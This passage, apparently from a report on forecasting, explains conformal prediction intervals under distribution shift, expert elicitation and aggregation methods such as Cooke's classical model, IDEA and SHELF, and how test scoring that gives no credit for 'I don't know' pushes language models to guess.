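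Ideally, the intervals would have 90% coverage in each situation separately, but Oancea (2026) points out in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* that no method can achieve this exactly from a finite record without further assumptions. A partial remedy is to group past errors by situation and calibrate each group separately. A 90% interval needs at least nine errors from its group, so the economist would need about 90 months of data to make one for volatile months, and could not make one for a kind of trouble that has happened fewer than nine times.

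### Changed inputs and changed relations

A model predicts an outcome Y, such as cod mortality, from inputs X, such as the amount of capelin. The probability of seeing a particular pair is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

Distribution shift means that the conditions a model is used in differ from those it learned from. The difference can be in P(X), how often each input occurs, or in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcome. If capelin become scarce more often, but cod still die at the same rate for any given amount of capelin, only P(X) has changed. This is input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the cod learn to live on something else, P(Y | X) has changed, because the same amount of capelin now implies a different death rate.

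Past data can sometimes repair an input shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) does it by giving each past error a weight

w(x) = (how common inputs like x are now)/(how common they were in the record).

In the inflation example, suppose that half of all months become volatile. The old interval of ±1 point now covers only 50% of outcomes. Each error from a volatile month gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each error from a normal month gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted interval is ±2.6 points. It covers all the normal months and 80% of the volatile ones, which restores coverage to 90%.

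Suppose instead that firms also start passing on oil prices more quickly, and errors in volatile months now range from 2 to 6 points. The relation has changed, and the weighted interval of ±2.6 covers about 58% of outcomes. Restoring 90% would take ±5.2 points, but the record contains no error larger than 3, so no choice of weights can produce that interval. Recalibrating on the past can therefore repair an input shift at most. Even then, someone has to know or estimate the weights well, and inputs like the new ones must already have occurred. (In a variant that *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes, the new inputs depend on the data already collected, which is one way in which a forecast can alter what it predicts.)

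Oancea compared the two kinds of change in simulations of 3,000 observations each, with a target coverage of 90%. When the inputs shifted, ordinary split conformal prediction still covered 89.9% of outcomes, presumably because the model's errors were about as large for the new inputs as for the old ones. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, coverage fell to 42.4%. Both changes began before calibration ended, so the calibration errors already included some from the new conditions. When the outcomes jumped to a higher level and became noisier, coverage was 52.3%.

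Machine-learning researchers found the same problem in neural networks' confidence estimates. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts. In later work, larger models trained on more data tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar material.

Language models can still be overconfident when the data change. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a calibration set of earlier questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on data unlike the calibration set. A method that changed the training did better. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their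 confidence on mathematics problems, then tested them on science questions and trivia. Its method outperformed the strongest comparable one on two sets of these questions, but some miscalibration remained.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method, one version of which used the probabilities a model assigns to its own words to predict how far its repeated answers would agree. This worked well on familiar data, but the relation between the probabilities and the agreement was different on new mathematics problems, and the corrected confidence was worse than the raw probabilities. Only the questions changed in these tests, since all of them had settled answers, whereas in an economy the answers can change as well.

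### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues worked out how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when exchangeability fails. They measure the difference between two distributions by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Let d_i be the distance between the distribution of past observation i and that of the coming one. If the observations are independent,

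lost coverage ≤ 2 × (w̃₁d₁ + w̃₂d₂ + … + w̃ₙdₙ),

where w̃_i = w_i/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) is the share of the total weight that goes to observation i. The weights here are fixed in advance. They need not match any known shift in the inputs, and if the data turn out to be exchangeable after all, they do not harm the guarantee.

With equal weights and a distance of 0.02 for every past observation, the loss is at most 4 percentage points. With a distance of 0.5, the formula allows a loss of 100 points, so it gives no protection.

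The formula suggests giving less weight to observations that probably differ from the next one, and in a changing system those are usually the oldest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same advice. One way is to multiply an error's weight by ρ, a number slightly below 1, for each step into the past. If the system changed abruptly k observations ago and has been stable since, Barber and colleagues show that the loss is at most ρ^k.

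However, discounting old errors faster lowers the coverage that a finite interval can target. When the record is long, past errors carry a share ρ of the total weight and the coming observation carries the rest, so an interval with a target coverage of ρ or more is infinitely wide.

| ρ | Observations after the change before the loss is sure to be under 5 points | Targets with a finite interval |
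|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 299 | Below 99% |
| 0.95 | 59 | Below 95% |
| 0.90 | 29 | Below 90% |

With ρ = 0.95, an economist who makes monthly forecasts would have to wait almost five years after the change for this assurance. With ρ = 0.90, the wait is under two and a half years, but 90% intervals are always infinitely wide.

These are worst cases, which allow for the possibility that old errors are no guide to new ones. In a simulation by Barber and colleagues with two abrupt changes in 2,000 observations, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 83.5% coverage against a 90% target. Weighting with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage to 88.4% but widened the average interval from 6.0 units to 6.8. When the forecasting model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage rose to 90.6% and the average width fell to 4.1 units, so updating the model helped more than adjusting the intervals around an old one.

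They also measured how time order affects coverage in real data. They predicted how much electricity passed between two Australian states, using 3,444 observations from the late 1990s. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes. They then shuffled the same observations into random order, which makes them exchangeable, and coverage rose to 89.9%. Most of the loss in the original order came from a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were unusually noisy. Weighting brought coverage in the original order up to 89.0%.

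Nobody can calculate the bound for a real forecast, because it depends on the distribution of something that has not happened yet. When forecasters choose the weights by looking at the data, the bound uses a more complicated set of distances, and *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that a single series of observations is not enough to compute them. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if the next observation bears no resemblance to the past, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

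### Widening the range after a miss

Another approach is to leave the past errors alone and adjust the target. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, the forecaster updates the permitted share of misses after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss).

Here α is the long-run target miss rate, α(t) is the value used for forecast t, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ sets how strongly the forecaster reacts to each outcome. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a hit raises α(t) by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0045, so one miss cancels nine hits. The table shows the target coverage for the next interval, starting each time from 90%.

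| What has just happened | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hits in a row | 89% | 80% |
| 1 miss | 90.45% | 94.5% |
| 2 misses in a row | 90.9% | 99% |
| 3 misses in a row | 91.35% | Infinitely wide |

With the small step, the target passes 95% only after 12 misses in a row, a full year of monthly forecasts. With the large step, two misses raise it to 99%, but a quiet spell narrows the intervals a lot, possibly before a crisis. (A forecaster with only 19 past errors would already have an infinite range at 99%.) *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) confirms that results are very sensitive to γ. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to match the step to how much the right value of α(t) varies over time, but a forecaster can hardly know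 this beforehand.

The rule uses only hits and misses, whatever the step. Only a miss can lower α(t). If a government announces in January that a new tax will start in June, α(t) does not respond until the tax has pushed outcomes outside the interval. For forecasts made a year ahead, the forecaster may not learn of the first miss caused by a change until a year after issuing the interval.

The rule does have a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes whatever. If α(t) falls below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and can't hit. So α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T forecasts gives

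α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (αT − number of misses),

and since the left side is limited, the right side must be too. Starting from α(1) = 0.1, the share of misses can differ from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.005, this bound is 181/T, so it takes 3,620 forecasts to guarantee coverage within 5 percentage points of the target. That is more than 14 years of forecasts made every trading day, or about 300 years of monthly forecasts. With γ = 0.05, it takes 380 forecasts, or nearly 32 years of monthly forecasts. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the misses occur. A forecaster who gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage.

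The rule did much better than its worst case when Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They highlighted four for which a fixed target had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed close to 90% on all of them. But daily data let the rule correct itself about 250 times a year, while monthly economic figures allow 12 corrections and an annual fishery survey allows one. Gibbs and Candès also averaged coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so a few bad weeks at the start of the crisis would barely change the average.

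### Forty-eight economic series

Oancea tested seven conformal methods on 48 economic and financial series in August 2026. The series were annual inflation, measured monthly, for the euro area and each of the 27 EU countries, 13 US and energy series, and seven daily financial series. Every method put 90% intervals around the same one-step-ahead forecasts. For most of the inflation series, the test ran from January 2019 to December 2025, which included the inflation surge of 2021–23.

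| Method | Average coverage | Worst series | Series below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 |
| Rolling (recent errors only) | 84.1% | 65.5% | 16 |
| Conformal PID | 82.5% | 65.5% | 20 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 |
| Adaptive, one step size | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 |
| Adaptive, several step sizes | 88.3% | 80.8% | 0 |
| Oancea's method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 |

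Conformal PID adjusts the width of the interval directly. The strongly adaptive method combines several adaptive rules that start at different times. Oancea's method weights past errors by how recent they are and how similar the conditions were to current ones, then adds an adaptive rule.

On average, the "90%" intervals from split conformal prediction missed more than twice as often as they should have. They were also generally the narrowest, so a reader who trusted the most precise-looking intervals would have picked the least reliable ones.

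Part of the problem was the forecasting model, which Oancea fitted once and never updated. It used decision trees, which can't predict inflation much higher than any in their training data. A simple linear model had typical errors about half as large. Intervals built around its forecasts covered 89.1% of outcomes with the strongly adaptive method and 90.1% with Oancea's, so most of the difference between the methods disappeared. As in the simulation by Barber and colleagues, a better forecasting model made the choice of interval method less important.

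Oancea removed the parts of the new method one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the adaptive rule, the average distance from 90% coverage grew from 2.6 to 5.1 points. Without the preference for recent errors, it grew to 3.6. Removing the parts that look for past periods with similar conditions barely changed coverage.

The intervals with better coverage were also wider. Oancea scored each interval by its width plus, when the outcome fell outside, 20 times the distance by which it missed. The strongly adaptive method scored best on 32 of the 48 series and Oancea's on six. The strongly adaptive intervals were about a fifth narrower, but their coverage was below 85% on 20 series. A central bank would probably prefer the wider intervals if it publishes a 90% range and expects critics to check it.

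The evidence on the surge is weaker than these averages suggest. In charts for Germany and Romania, Oancea's intervals widened as soon as conditions changed, while those of the method with several step sizes widened later and lost coverage in the meantime. But the study gives no separate coverage figures for the surge. On the inflation series, Oancea's method covered about 88% of outcomes overall, missing roughly ten months in 84. If all ten misses fell in the 36 months of 2021–23, coverage in those years was only 72%. The 28 inflation series also went through the same shock, so they are closer to one test than to 28 independent ones.

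All the methods did worse further ahead. At twelve steps, a year for most of the series, Oancea's method covered 84.2% of outcomes and the strongly adaptive one 78.6%. Oancea released each outcome to the methods here only when a real forecaster would have seen it, so the adaptive rules were always adjusting to old outcomes. The two methods with no adaptive rule, split and rolling, now ranked best on the combined score. For one series, Oancea's method gave an infinite interval for up to 17% of the long-range forecasts. Infinite intervals are inconvenient, but they are a fair way to show that the formula has too few relevant errors.

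### A new admissions rule

In *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, Mai and Kang (2026) forecast first-year enrolment in each degree programme at Vietnamese universities. Each programme publishes a quota, and in 2024 nearly 63% of the programmes they studied reported enrolling exactly that number. Mai and Kang's 90% prediction intervals covered 89.3% of the 2024 outcomes at universities left out of the training data.

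In 2025 the government abolished the separate early admission rounds and put all applicants through a single national round. Mai and Kang applied the 2024 intervals unchanged to 2,179 programmes, and coverage fell to 74.6%. A stricter calibration, which used universities excluded from model fitting, gave slightly lower coverage, at 71.7%.

The intervals also became narrower as the forecasts got worse. Their average width fell from 65.6 students to 51.2, while the average error rose from 11.3 to 18.5. The method widened intervals for programmes that looked hard to predict, based partly on how far the previous year's intake had been from the quota. Many programmes had matched their quotas exactly in 2024, so they looked very predictable in 2025, but the share with an exact match then dropped to about 10%. Both kinds of shift contributed, because the inputs had moved towards values that used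 to indicate predictability and those values no longer did.

Intervals of constant width had better overall coverage, at 83.3%, but for the largest fifth of programmes they covered only 65.8%, compared with 76.4% for the intervals that varied in width. A planner at a large programme would therefore have been worse off using constant-width intervals.

The study is good evidence that coverage can collapse within a year, but weaker evidence about how much of the loss was due to the new admission rule. The students of 2025 were also the first to take a redesigned national exam. The number of universities reporting an intake that exactly matched the quota in every programme fell from 71 to 3, which suggests that some of the 2024 figures were copied from the quota. Of the 298 universities in the 2024 data, 141 had not yet published their 2025 intake, so nobody knows how the intervals would have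 performed there.

An adaptive rule would have helped little, because all the programmes fill their places at the same time, once a year. In 2025, 25.4% of the outcomes fell outside the intervals. If the forecaster entered that figure as the year's "miss" with γ = 0.005, the target for 2026 would rise from 90% to 90.08%. A much larger γ would help in 2026, but the formula could not have widened the intervals for 2025.

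The admission rules changed before the students enrolled, so people could have been more cautious in time. They could not have calculated how wide the intervals should be, but they had good reason to doubt the 90% figure. An AI system that reads regulations and news could raise the same doubt before the first miss.

### What a quoted interval can claim

An AI system that quotes the inflation range of 1.6% to 4.4% can say that ranges built this way would contain the outcome 90% of the time if the coming year is like the 19 years that supplied the forecast errors. It should name those years and say what has changed since, such as a new tax or central bank policy. It can also report how often the method's recent ranges contained the outcome, and it should do so if the figure is 78% instead of 90%.

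The 90% guarantee is an average over normal and volatile years, so the system should not present it as the chance for this particular year given everything now known about it. If the coming year already looks volatile, the average does not apply to it. Nineteen errors are also too few to support any claim about a 1-in-100 outcome. Users may ask more questions in a crisis than in quiet times, and the coverage they experience will then be lower than the average for the whole series.

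The errors also have to come from the same forecaster. If an AI system reads the news and raises the forecast from 3.0% to 3.5%, it can't simply reuse the old ±1.4 points, because that figure describes the errors of the unadjusted model. Oancea raises a similar difficulty for central banks, whose staff adjust their models' forecasts by judgement.

Intervals are harder to set for a language model's own forecasts. Companies replace their models far more often than once a year, so no current model has a 19-year record of annual forecasts. Asking a model to "forecast" inflation in 2010 does not help, because its training data probably includes the outcome, which would make its errors misleadingly small. Without a real record, it has no measured errors to base a range on, and the ranges that language models state unaided tend to miss the actual outcome too often. A language model would usually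 do better to run a fixed statistical model and quote an interval based on that model's errors.

The manager who asks about northern cod in 2031 cannot do even this. A 90% interval needs nine errors, which would take 45 years of separate five-year forecasts to collect. Those years include the collapse of the stock and three decades of moratorium, so many of the errors would come from a very different fishery. Overlapping forecasts would provide errors faster, but neighbouring errors would share most of the same years.

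## What expert elicitation teaches about asking for and combining judgements

When managers have no usable record of past forecasts, they often ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. It deals with the problem of getting a sound probability from someone who knows a subject well but has seen few comparable outcomes, and AI systems share that problem.

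Ecologists often use experts because the data that a decision needs are frequently missing, and waiting for more can make things worse. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) point out in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that agencies may treat these judgements just like measurements, and that measurements may never replace them. Experts have also estimated whether Asian carp would become established in Lake Erie and, in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), how much food prices would change.

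Experts make predictable mistakes. They anchor on irrelevant numbers, rely too much on events that come easily to mind, and give ranges that are too narrow. In a meeting, one confident speaker can sway the others. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence from many fields that experience, education and peers' recommendations are unrelated to skill at judging under uncertainty, so choosing a more eminent expert doesn't reliably help.

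### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model measures that skill directly. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, set out the procedure:

1. The analysts write test questions, usually 10 to 15, from the experts' field. The analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question and every question of real interest.
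3. The analysts count where the true answers fall. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of answers should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest.
4. They score how well the counts match these shares, and multiply this by an information score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions.
5. They average the experts' distributions, weighting each by its score. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

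The match in step 4 is called statistical accuracy. Let n be the number of test questions, p_i the expected share of answers in interval i, and s_i the actual share. The analysts calculate

2n × Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i)

and look up the probability of a value at least this large in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, some possible results are:

| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
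|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The expert in the last row scores worst because all ten central estimates are too high, even though the 90% ranges contain every answer. The expert in the second row gave ranges that missed four of the ten answers. A well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in eighty sets of questions. But with only ten questions, the score is 0.10, which is still above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling someone inaccurate.

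Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range. If the expert in the second row had twice the information score of the expert in the first, the second expert would still get only about 20% of the weight and the first about 80%, so precise-looking answers don't make up for poor accuracy.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected the results of 49 such studies. About three-quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05.

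### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), experts research the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers, discuss the evidence and any ambiguity in the wording, and privately revise their estimates. They don't have to agree. An analyst combines the revised estimates, usually with equal weights. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

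Under the protocol, experts often answer a question in four steps, giving the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate, and finally their confidence that the range contains the truth. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this format reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to rescale their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best estimate is that 30% of a reef will bleach, with 60% confidence that the true figure is between 20% and 50%. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies each endpoint's distance from the best estimate by 90/60, which gives 15% to 60%. This assumes that the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, which is convenient but may make the tails too short.

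In a 2018 study, Hemming and colleagues recruited 76 people to forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, including starfish density, turtle strandings and water temperature. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups and scored the forecasts once monitoring data arrived. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual forecasts, and discussion improved the estimates further. Some individuals beat their group, but nobody could have identified them beforehand from their credentials.

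### The Sheffield framework

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) to produce a single distribution that a group of experts accepts. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and asks about their evidence and any interests they have in the result. Each expert privately gives a minimum, maximum, median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of numbers, shows the curves to everyone and leads a discussion.

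Experts may still disagree at the end of the discussion, so the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing all of it. They can answer without giving up their own views.

In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) compared the methods while planning a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and later as a group. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last.

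| Forecast | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores based on the whole distribution. However, the specialists were seeing the questions for the second time and could see everyone's earlier answers, so some of SHELF's advantage may come from the extra thought. The distributions they agreed on were also narrower than the others, which could reflect real learning or shared overconfidence.

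One specialist gave very different answers to the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people, and received no weight in the classical model. Without those questions, the specialist would have had the largest weight, at 45%. The discussion brought the answers closer together, so the problem may have been the unit of measurement rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Colleagues can find this kind of problem by discussing the answers, which a formula that only scores finished answers doesn't allow.

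### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

In an early review by Cooke and Goossens, weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the review scored the results with the same formula and test questions that had set the weights.

It is fairer to set the weights on some questions and score them on others. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later examined 40 studies in the same way and found no significant difference.

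*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) argues that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst hides one tail, the remaining record has an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. A hidden head would also get only 32%, so the forecast always leans away from the hidden answer.

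Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. In a larger set of studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49, which would happen less than once in five million if the methods were equally good. Holding out a fifth of the questions probably doesn't remove all of the bias, so the real advantage may be slightly larger.

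The advantage of performance weights comes from sharper forecasts. In the 33 earlier studies, they roughly doubled the information score. On the held-out questions, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and about 0.5 expected from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. A decision-maker who needs a narrow range might accept the lower statistical accuracy, but one who mainly fears surprises might not.

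The winning score is still Cooke's own, and he co-wrote both papers. Hemming and colleagues' reef forecasts gave more mixed results. Their median group scored 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two versions of performance weighting that use the best cut-off. Statistical accuracy hardly changed. In some groups, the best estimates under these versions were less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues concluded that there is "no a-priori guarantee of improvement".

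Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which spreads luck and skill evenly. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies, so skill does differ. However, they estimate that it may not differ in about a fifth of panels, and the weights in those panels would mostly reflect noise. Weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts' weights varied between 0 and 1 depending on which 13 of the questions the analysts used.

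On this evidence, performance weights are worth using if the analysts can write good test questions, and equal weights are a reasonable fallback.

### Average the probabilities, not the estimates

The method used to average experts' forecasts can matter as much as the weight each expert gets. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities spreads the forecast over both ranges.

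In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533 because a few very high estimates pulled it up, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted one.

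Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that adding experts makes averaged point forecasts worse, because extreme errors keep turning up. This need not hold in every field. Diebold (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, reports that averaging improves forecasts of growth and inflation, although 5 to 10 forecasters provide most of the gain. Economists are presumably less likely to make extreme errors about inflation.

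### Twenty per cent, sixty per cent and forty per cent

Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a cod stock will fall below its limit if capelin become scarce. One says 20%, because she thinks the cod will find other food. The other says 60%, because he thinks the cod will starve. The equally weighted average is 40%, which neither expert believes.

For a single bet on this stock, 40% is reasonable if both experts deserve equal trust. But the figure doesn't show that they disagree about what cod can eat. A study of cod stomachs in years with few capelin might settle that disagreement.

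The average also understates the risk that several stocks will fall below their limits together. Suppose that there are five similar stocks, and that whichever expert is right about one is right about all of them. Each stock's chance of falling below its limit is then either 20% for all five or 60% for all five, with equal probability. If the stocks are otherwise independent, the chance that all five fall below their limits is (0.2⁵ + 0.6⁵)/2, or 3.9%. A manager who saw only the 40% average and treated the stocks as independent would calculate 0.4⁵, or 1%, and so underestimate the risk by a factor of almost four.

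Geometric pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of adding them, doesn't solve this. It gives 38%. And if one expert assigns an outcome a 0% chance, the combined chance is also 0%.

A report that gives the 40% should therefore also give both original figures, the reason for each, the weights, and the evidence that would decide between them. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives similar advice about computer models. Two models that disagree can improve a decision if their assumptions are open, but can lead to a bad one if people treat the models as equivalent.

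Consensus methods can hide disagreement too. In the motor neurone trial, weighting the specialists' judgements equally produced a distribution for how often the new test would detect certain cases, with peaks near 80% and 100% and a dip near 90%. Williams and colleagues thought it implausible that any one person would believe this, and preferred the single peak that the group agreed on. The single peak is better if the discussion resolved the disagreement, but the two peaks are more informative if the specialists only compromised.

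### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language-model agents in a version of Delphi, an older structured elicitation method in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, often anonymously. The paper reports accurate, calibrated estimates that respond to evidence, across three benchmarks and three reproductions of human expert studies. The reproductions are weaker evidence than the benchmarks, because a model may have read the original results in training and because agreeing with experts doesn't show that an estimate is correct.

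*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) gives several language models test questions and weights the models using Cooke's method, separately for each subject. Equal averaging and majority voting did about as well when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable models were added, whereas the test questions made it possible to identify those models. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they weren't best on every measure.

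Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future* recommends combining language models' forecasts in politics and economics. Philip Tetlock, who took part in the research, cautions that it compared the models with educated adults, not elite forecasters. In tournaments since then, the best AI systems have roughly matched elite forecasters.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk were more divided. Some worried that simulated experts are new and lack validation, but interest in testing them was strong because human experts are scarce and few know both AI and the field at risk. The report recommends putting the models through the same structured process as people.

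Language models can also assist human experts. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) uses them to propose which variables influence which when building a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. This is arguably safer than asking the models for probabilities, because a fishery scientist can strike out a wrong arrow between capelin and cod more easily than they can correct an unexplained 40%.

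### A hundred answers from one model

The analogy with a panel depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates.

| Correlation between errors | 5 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
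| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Human experts' judgements are not independent either, since experts read the same literature and often know one another. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts, based on where the true answers fell within each expert's distribution. At that level, a hundred experts provide little more information than ten. Cooke also found that agreement within a panel did not predict its performance.

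The 0.9 is only an illustration, but repeated answers from one language model could well be that closely related, because they come from the same network and the same training. Averaging them reduces the randomness in word choice but doesn't correct the model's errors about cod. Asking the model to answer first as a biologist and then as an economist may bring up different considerations, but it adds no new observations.

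Different models trained on similar text can disagree more, but they can still share a bias. In the measles test by Lee and colleagues, all 28 models forecast too low, so their average would have been too low as well. Test questions can identify the worst models, but no weighted average with positive weights can correct an error that all the models make in the same direction.

Independence also determines how confident the combined forecast should be. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two experts each reach 80% from separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both experts read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 80%. Ten copies of a language model that all give 80% are much closer to experts who read the same report. Giving each copy different documents, or a different statistical model to run,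 would make their forecasts more independent.

### What an AI system can copy

An AI system can adopt the four-step question by working out a low and a high value before its best estimate, then stating how likely the range is to contain the true value. The evidence that this reduces overconfidence comes from people, so developers would need to test it on language models. The system can also copy the private first round by making its own estimate before considering a user's suggestion, such as "I suppose it's about 10%?", and then explaining any revision. When it combines several answers, it should pool whole distributions and keep the reasons for any disagreement.

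AI systems may have their greatest advantage over human experts in the number of test questions they can answer. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that it takes 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. A panel of neurologists won't answer that many questions, but a language model can do so quickly. The questions should concern events after the model's training and cover many separate situations, because a hundred questions about one bad year for capelin provide little more information than one. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction to Cooke's score for this kind of dependence between questions.

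A useful record for the fishery manager would show how often the system's 90% ranges contained the next year's estimate across many fish stocks, along with the number of questions and the model version. It would show whether the manager can trust the system's ranges over one year, though it would not validate a forecast for 2031. If the one-year ranges are unreliable, the manager has little reason to trust the system's five-year forecasts.

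## Training models to report chance and ignorance

Developers can use a record of forecasts and outcomes to train a language model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring method therefore affects what the model learns to say about uncertainty.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, however small. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

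Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving no credit for "I don't know" is a major reason why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

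They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point and the same model should answer.

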